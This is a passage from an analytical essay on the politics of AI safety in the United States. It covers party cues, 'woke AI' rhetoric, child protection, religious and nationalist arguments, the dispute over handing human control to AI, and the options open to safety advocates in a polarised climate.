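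The party label seems to have made the difference. ChatGPT was more persuasive with people who read that its biases favoured no particular side than with people who read that it favoured their opponents. Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, as people do when they are defending their side. They also became less supportive of politicians using AI to research policy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The warnings affected both parties' supporters to a similar degree.

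However, opinions about a company's chatbot are different from opinions about AI regulation. Someone who thinks ChatGPT leans Democratic might want stricter rules for OpenAI, or might be wary of them, suspecting that Democrats would write them.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment in which Americans learned about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates. Survey respondents also rated whether AI regulation should focus on safety or innovation, on a scale from 1 (safety) to 7 (innovation). Republicans averaged 3.1, slightly towards safety, so in 2024 they were not yet treating innovation as their party's position.

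Toscano and Stone's experiment on local elections varied both the candidates' party and their AI policy, but it measured whether people would vote for the candidate, not whether they liked the policy.

An ordinary poll can't show whether naming a leader changes people's views, as an experiment can. In December 2025, the progressive campaign group Demand Progress (2025) told Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were the main supporters of a bill to block state AI laws, and asked whether Democratic leaders should support or oppose it. Every Democrat heard Trump's name, so the poll can't show how many would have opposed the bill anyway.

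### Does AI resist polarisation, or has it not been tested?

Battiston and colleagues favour the more hopeful explanation and suggest that AI may not follow the path of earlier economic shocks because nobody knows who will win or lose. Most people hold moderate views, so populists gain little from extreme positions, and mainstream parties can't tell which voters to appeal to.

The fight over pre-emption gives this view some support. In a 2025 poll by Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, Republicans opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws by 50% to 31%, although their leaders in Congress were promoting it (*New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*). Party cues can also be weaker in real life than in experiments. Skytte's *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (2025) found that cues in actual news reports barely changed most people's views on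 policy.

But Republican voters had no clear cue about pre-emption, because their party was openly divided over it, as the Daily Herald reported in late 2025. Many voters had probably never heard of the proposal. Skytte's result also concerns the effect of reading a little news, while the climate divide grew over years of news coverage.

It is therefore more likely that leaders have not yet given strong cues on AI. Battiston and colleagues did their fieldwork in 2024, when leaders were saying almost nothing about it. Jacobson and colleagues attribute the early agreement among state legislators partly to the absence of established party positions. Trump and leading Democrats began to argue in earnest about AI's dangers only in September 2026, and Trump's signals since then have been mixed.

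The missing experiment would be simple to run but would need a large sample. Researchers could describe the same testing law to everyone, then tell a random third that Trump supports it, another third that he opposes it, and the rest nothing about him. If 70% of Republicans support the law when they hear nothing about Trump, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change would require about 1,300 Republicans in each group (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.05²). Most of the polls on AI have interviewed fewer than 1,300 Republicans in total.

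## Will AI safety be argued over in cultural terms?

A Republican leader could attack an AI testing law as a cost to companies or as censorship, and only the second is a cultural argument. Politicians already make moral and cultural arguments about AI, but these don't all favour the same side. American conservatives have heard both that AI safety is a left-wing attempt to control speech and that badly controlled AI threatens children, faith and human dignity.

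### Three tests of a cultural issue

Abortion and immigration are clear examples of sociocultural issues. Three tests would show whether AI safety is becoming one:

- *Values*: opinion follows the libertarian-authoritarian dimension more closely than the economic one.
- *Arguments*: leaders argue from identity or morality more than from costs or technical risk.
- *Membership*: people treat a position on the issue as a sign of which group someone belongs to.

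So far, opinion on AI regulation mostly doesn't divide along cultural values. Libertarians and authoritarians in Britain differ over police facial recognition, but people's views on state intervention are generally a better guide to whether they want AI regulated.

It also seems to fail the membership test, because a person's view of AI rules is a weak guide to their party. Suppose a town has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and you know only that one resident wants significant regulation of AI. In Verasight's April 2026 poll, 65% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted this, so the chance that she is a Democrat is 0.65 ÷ (0.65 + 0.54), or 55%, barely better than a coin toss. If you knew instead that she thinks human activity is the main cause of global warming, a view Gallup found among 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans, the chance would be 76%.

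A position can become a marker of group identity before opinion actually divides along group lines, if people wrongly believe that only the other side holds it. *Artificial Debates*, an essay on AI and populism, claims that admitting to using AI is already shameful in polite society, but it gives no survey evidence for this and notes that half of Americans use the technology. Bloom and Makridis also found little sign that AI use at work follows party loyalty.

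AI safety comes closest to passing the arguments test. The table lists the main moral and cultural arguments in use.

| Argument | Example | Effect on frontier rules | Does it belong to one party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety is censorship, or "woke" | Donald Trump, July 2025 | Against | Yes, Republicans |
| Protect children and families | Minnesota's deepfake law, 2026 | Indirectly for | No |
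| Protect human dignity | Pope Leo XIV, May and October 2026 | For | No |
| Beat China | Trump, September 2026 | Mostly against, but for export controls | No, though Republicans use it more |
| Defend ordinary people against a technological elite | Bernie Sanders, early 2026 | Both | No |
| Don't surrender decisions to AI | Wes Moore, November 2026 | Unclear | No |

### The two meanings of "safety"

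"AI safety" can mean preventing a catastrophe or limiting what chatbots say. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, from 2024, explains how the meanings became mixed. Researchers first used the phrase for the danger that an advanced AI might turn against humanity. Other specialists then warned about software that discriminated by race or gender when assessing loans or job applications. After ChatGPT came out, companies added "guardrails" to stop their products from producing lies and hate speech.

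Some of these guardrails caused new mistakes. An image generator adjusted to stop it showing only white professionals might also depict America's founding fathers as Black. Many people on the right took such mistakes as proof that technology companies were building their politics into their products, and Elon Musk campaigned to have the guardrails removed.

Trump made this complaint official policy in July 2025. His order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion "an existential threat to reliable AI", using a word that safety researchers apply to threats to human survival. Announcing the order, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal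 dollars*, 2025).

People who object to "woke AI" don't always object to regulation. The Trump administration opposes most AI rules. Its order covers only what the government buys, and says Washington should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. But in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, proposed going further. Truthout's *Trump's FTC Is Threatening to Punish Big Tech for "Woke AI"* reports that the commission could take legal action against companies that don't clearly warn users about "ideologically motivated distortions" in their chatbots' answers.

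People who oppose limits on speech can come to oppose rules against catastrophe too, because both are called safety. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance promised that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship", according to Deseret News (2025), and also said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (The Spectator, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). The free-market R Street Institute, in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, welcomed the speech as a break with earlier summits, where campaigners had tried to slow or pause AI development. Those campaigners were mostly worried about disaster rather than offensive chatbots.

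The clearest case of this spread came on 27 February 2026, when Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in a post that Common Dreams' *Trump Cuts Off Anthropic, AI Firm That Stood Against Killer Robots* quotes in full. Trump used the same label even though the company's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance had nothing to do with what a chatbot says about race or gender.

Despite the label, the administration has acted on dangerous capabilities. In June 2026, it imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models after someone found a way around their safeguards, and the company shut down access to them. Masnick (2026), on the technology blog Techdirt, notes that investors who had once warned that Joe Biden would shut down powerful models were now cheering Trump for doing so. Vance had left room for such action in Paris when he said that safety concerns need not all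 "go out the window", as the conservative article *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* reports (Hodges, 2025).

The wording of a bill can make the confusion worse. If one "AI safety" bill requires companies to check hiring software for racial bias and to test frontier models for help with bioweapons, opponents can defeat both requirements by attacking the first. In Illinois, one AI bill lost some Republican votes because of a clause about race. A narrower bill is harder to call woke. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were working on a bill that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them.

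### Children and families

Even politicians who dislike content rules usually make an exception for children. RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025) reports that in Paris, Vance distinguished between stopping a predator from preying on a child online and stopping an adult from reading an opinion the government considers misinformation.

A dispute in Minnesota shows how awkward it is to oppose child protection. The state banned AI tools that create fake nude images of real people, which harassers had used against women and girls. Musk's company xAI asked a federal judge to block the law and lost in the summer of 2026. Truthout reports that Tim Walz, the state's Democratic governor, called Musk a "creep". It also reports that three girls sued xAI in March, alleging that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of children.

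Laws like Minnesota's don't apply specifically to frontier models, because even a crude program can produce a fake image. They may still help efforts to regulate those models by getting legislators used to the idea that AI companies have legal duties. But they could also hinder those efforts if a legislator who has voted to protect children from chatbots tells voters that she has dealt with AI safety.

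### Human dignity and religion

Pope Leo XIV has made the best-known religious case for controlling AI. His first encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, came out on 25 May 2026. In a passage quoted by LaPresse (2026), he warns of "new forms of dehumanisation" and calls remaining human an urgent duty.

On 30 October, Pope Leo told AI researchers at the Vatican that machines are "tools, not persons" and that giving them legal rights would obscure the responsibility of the people who make them. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must always stay under human oversight, according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'*.

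Leo draws practical demands from his moral argument. The encyclical called for robust regulation, and in October he asked for shared standards, independent oversight and ways to challenge decisions about AI, as the Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* reports. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, co-sponsored the meeting. A pre-release test by an independent body would fit these demands well, though Leo didn't propose a particular law.

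Some of the pope's most prominent critics are technology investors who support Trump. *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, from the newsletter Letters from Leo, which campaigns for the pope's views, reports that Marc Andreessen posted a meme mocking Leo in November 2025 and later deleted it. In June 2026, Peter Thiel said the pope was "working for the Chinese Communists". But Republican voters don't necessarily side with the investors. Leo's statement about AI was much more popular than Andreessen's when Toscano and Stone showed voters both without saying who had made them.

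The dignity argument could make AI a cultural issue in which traditionalists favour safety rules. Complaints about "woke AI" suggest that people who value tradition should oppose such rules. The pope gives them a reason to support the rules by arguing that unregulated AI threatens the traditional understanding of what a human being is. Religious people in New Zealand were slightly more supportive of strict AI regulation long before Leo became pope. If conservative churchgoers hear both arguments, the effects may partly cancel out.

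### The nation and China

Trump's main argument against slowing AI development is national rivalry. Basu reports that in Ireland on 13 September 2026, Trump dismissed safety warnings as the work of "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins". This argument appeals to national pride as well as economic interest, and it makes supporters of regulation look disloyal, which a complaint about compliance costs wouldn't do.

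Leo objected in October that people who see AI "merely as a race to be won" risk forgetting those who are left behind (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Report from the Vatican*).

Fear of China can also justify restrictions. In November 2026, members of both parties were trying to add limits on AI chip exports to the annual defence bill, with support from the House's Republican speaker and Democratic leader. According to Lau and colleagues, one proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. Trump's administration had agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell a powerful chip to approved Chinese customers, so politicians who want to beat China disagree about what that requires.

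Export controls affect who can build frontier AI, but they don't make American models safer. A senator could vote for a strict chip ban and against domestic testing requirements, and give the same reason for both.

### The people against the elite

Populists divide society into ordinary people and a corrupt elite, and they can easily cast AI companies as that elite. In early 2026, Bernie Sanders called for a pause on new data centres to ensure that AI benefited workers, "not just billionaires". A few weeks earlier, Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, had proposed letting local governments block data centres and warned of "an age of darkness and deceit". An essay in UnHerd (2026) describes them as early members of a cross-party coalition of "Humanists" opposed to "Tech Accelerationists".

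*Artificial Debates* predicts something more radical, arguing that a politician who promises to ban AI will have a simpler message than one who promises careful regulation. That politician can also dismiss anyone who defends the technology as a paid servant of the companies or a useful idiot. Polls give this mixed support. Large majorities distrust AI companies, but few voters choose even a temporary ban when safety standards are also an option.

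Opponents of regulation can use the anti-elite argument too. In September 2026, Trump's allies among technology investors called the safety warnings a ploy by the biggest AI companies to get rules that suited them. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they were so worried, instead of asking Washington to slow their competitors. *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) reports a similar suspicion that the campaign is meant to sideline American companies that favour open-source models, which anyone can download and change.

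Sacks has a point about motives, since large companies can afford lawyers and testing teams more easily than small ones. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival, which is a good reason to want a rule that binds everyone. Legislators can reduce large companies' advantage by exempting small developers, as the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold would.

### The argument over surrendering to AI

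A dispute in November 2026 brought unusually grand moral language into the debate. Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once that was safe. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, and also cited an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

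Executives at rival companies had already attacked this idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said losing all control over the future in return for a cure for cancer was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*.

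Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces much of his post, in which he argues that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI, even if an AI could make decisions faster or better. Castro (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei also said the report had confused letting AI govern a society with letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its story.

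Amodei's distinction is useful, but it doesn't cover everything he has said. His February remark that society will want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI fits the driving example. But his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes, as one possibility and not a plan, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values. Deciding who gets what is a large part of politics, so this would be much closer to governing than driving a car is.

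Hardly anyone in the dispute publicly defended giving up human control. Amodei and his rivals all say they want to keep it, and all of them sell products that do more and more work without it. For this reason, Amodei accused unnamed competitors of "vibes-based" positioning. Since almost every voter would presumably agree that humans should stay in charge, the question can't split the public as abortion does. People could still use it to discredit others by accusing them of secretly wanting humans to lose control.

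That could hurt the campaign for frontier rules, which Anthropic helps to fund. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, told Mills that the expectation of a handover was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though he added that not everyone there welcomes it. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, but opponents of regulation could still quote Ball to suggest that safety campaigners want machines to rule. Supporters could reply just as simply that people who want humans in charge should want shutdown requirements and limits on AI that builds its own successors. Amodei wrote that limits on such AI may be needed.

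Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, joined in within days. He cited the Book of Genesis and said that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Democrats use scripture less often than Republicans do, so this suggests that the religious argument is not confined to one party. Mills reports that some AI executives fear that talk of handing decisions over to AI will add to the public backlash.

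### Jobs, bills and corporate power

Economic arguments are more prominent in elections than any of these, because they concern things voters can see. In a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Castro, 77% of Americans worried that data centres would raise electricity costs and 57% opposed building one in their community. UnHerd notes that employers had named AI as a factor in nearly 55,000 American layoffs by the end of 2025.

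These arguments lead most naturally to laws other than the ones safety campaigners want. People worried about their electricity bills may want data centre owners to pay for new power lines, and people worried about their jobs may want retraining or a tax on automation. Neither group has an obvious reason to care whether a laboratory tests if its next model could help someone make bioweapons. A pause on new data centres could slow frontier development by limiting computing power, but companies might build in another state or country instead.

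Of the economic arguments, the one about corporate power fits rules on frontier AI best. People can reasonably think that a handful of companies shouldn't decide alone what risks everyone else will run, whether or not they believe AI could cause a catastrophe. But this is also the economic argument most likely to divide the parties, since Democrats are much more worried than Republicans that AI will increase inequality. AI could therefore become a partisan issue even if it stays out of the culture war.

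An economic grievance can also turn into a cultural one. UnHerd argues that this happened to factory workers, whose anger over lost jobs became part of a political identity built partly on resentment of educated professionals. Those professionals may now lose their own jobs. Lawyers, journalists and policy staff have more influence over public debate than factory workers did, so their anger could spread faster, though nobody knows whether it would take the same form.

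### How should safety advocates respond?

Advocates of AI safety disagree about how to respond to the prospect of political polarisation. Some want to stay out of party politics, some want to give each side its own reasons to care, and others would accept help from whichever party offers it.

The best argument for staying non-partisan is that a federal safety law can't pass without Republican votes and may not last without them. Advocates who take this view think the movement should be strict about what it says, because a campaigner who writes about abortion as well as testing frontier models gives many readers a reason to ignore both. They also want to keep some distance from campaigns against biased algorithms, which conservatives already see as left-wing, but without attacking them. Their favourite precedent is the ozone layer, where scientists presented a clear technical problem, industry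 helped to find substitutes for the harmful chemicals, and the issue never became a lasting party dispute.

Advocates can't keep an issue politically neutral if their opponents treat it as partisan. Climate campaigners appealed to concern for polar bears and the future of everyone's children, but climate change still became one of the most partisan issues in America. Anthropic told the Pentagon that it would strongly prefer to keep serving the military, with two safeguards, and Trump still called the company radical left.

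Tailored messages are meant to give each side its own reason to support safety rules. In July 2026, the pro-regulation group Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). A campaigner could talk to churchgoers about human dignity, to parents about chatbots and to trade unionists about corporate power. The climate experiments suggest that the messenger matters too, and some Republicans are willing to speak in favour of caution. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, said in September that Amodei's warnings had convinced him that "we must slow down development".

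The weakness of this approach is that people's reasons for supporting AI safety affect which laws they will accept. A voter who supports it to beat China may back export controls but reject an international agreement that binds both countries. One who supports it out of distrust for big technology companies may reject any bill that Anthropic supports. A coalition built this way could agree that AI should be safe but split over the text of the law. Campaigners also can't keep their audiences separate, since anyone can find online what a group tells the other side.

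The midterms strengthened the case for a partisan ally. Major reforms have often passed because one party made them a priority, and a party can provide staff, hearings and years of attention that are hard to get for a nonpartisan cause. Lau and colleagues report that, besides Congress, Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. States can pass laws without Republican votes in Washington, and companies often have to follow a large state's rules to operate there.

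Advocates who oppose an alliance reply that Democrats would reshape the issue to suit themselves. Many people on the left think AI is overhyped and care more about deepfakes, discrimination and jobs, so tests for catastrophic risks could become a low priority. Republican voters might also turn against safety rules because Democrats had promoted them, as Merkley and Stecula think happened with climate change. A later Congress could then override the state laws.

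The history of gun control suggests that some AI safety rules might keep support in both parties even if the issue were argued over in cultural terms. Gun control has divided the parties bitterly since the late 1970s, after the National Rifle Association turned from hunting and marksmanship to fighting gun laws. Yet most voters in both parties still support some restrictions, such as keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders. Basic tests for frontier models could also keep support in both parties, though licensing or a pause probably would not.

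An organisation could combine these strategies by working with Democrats in the states they govern and insisting on Republican co-sponsors in Congress. This would depend on voters in Texas paying little attention to who celebrated a new law in California.
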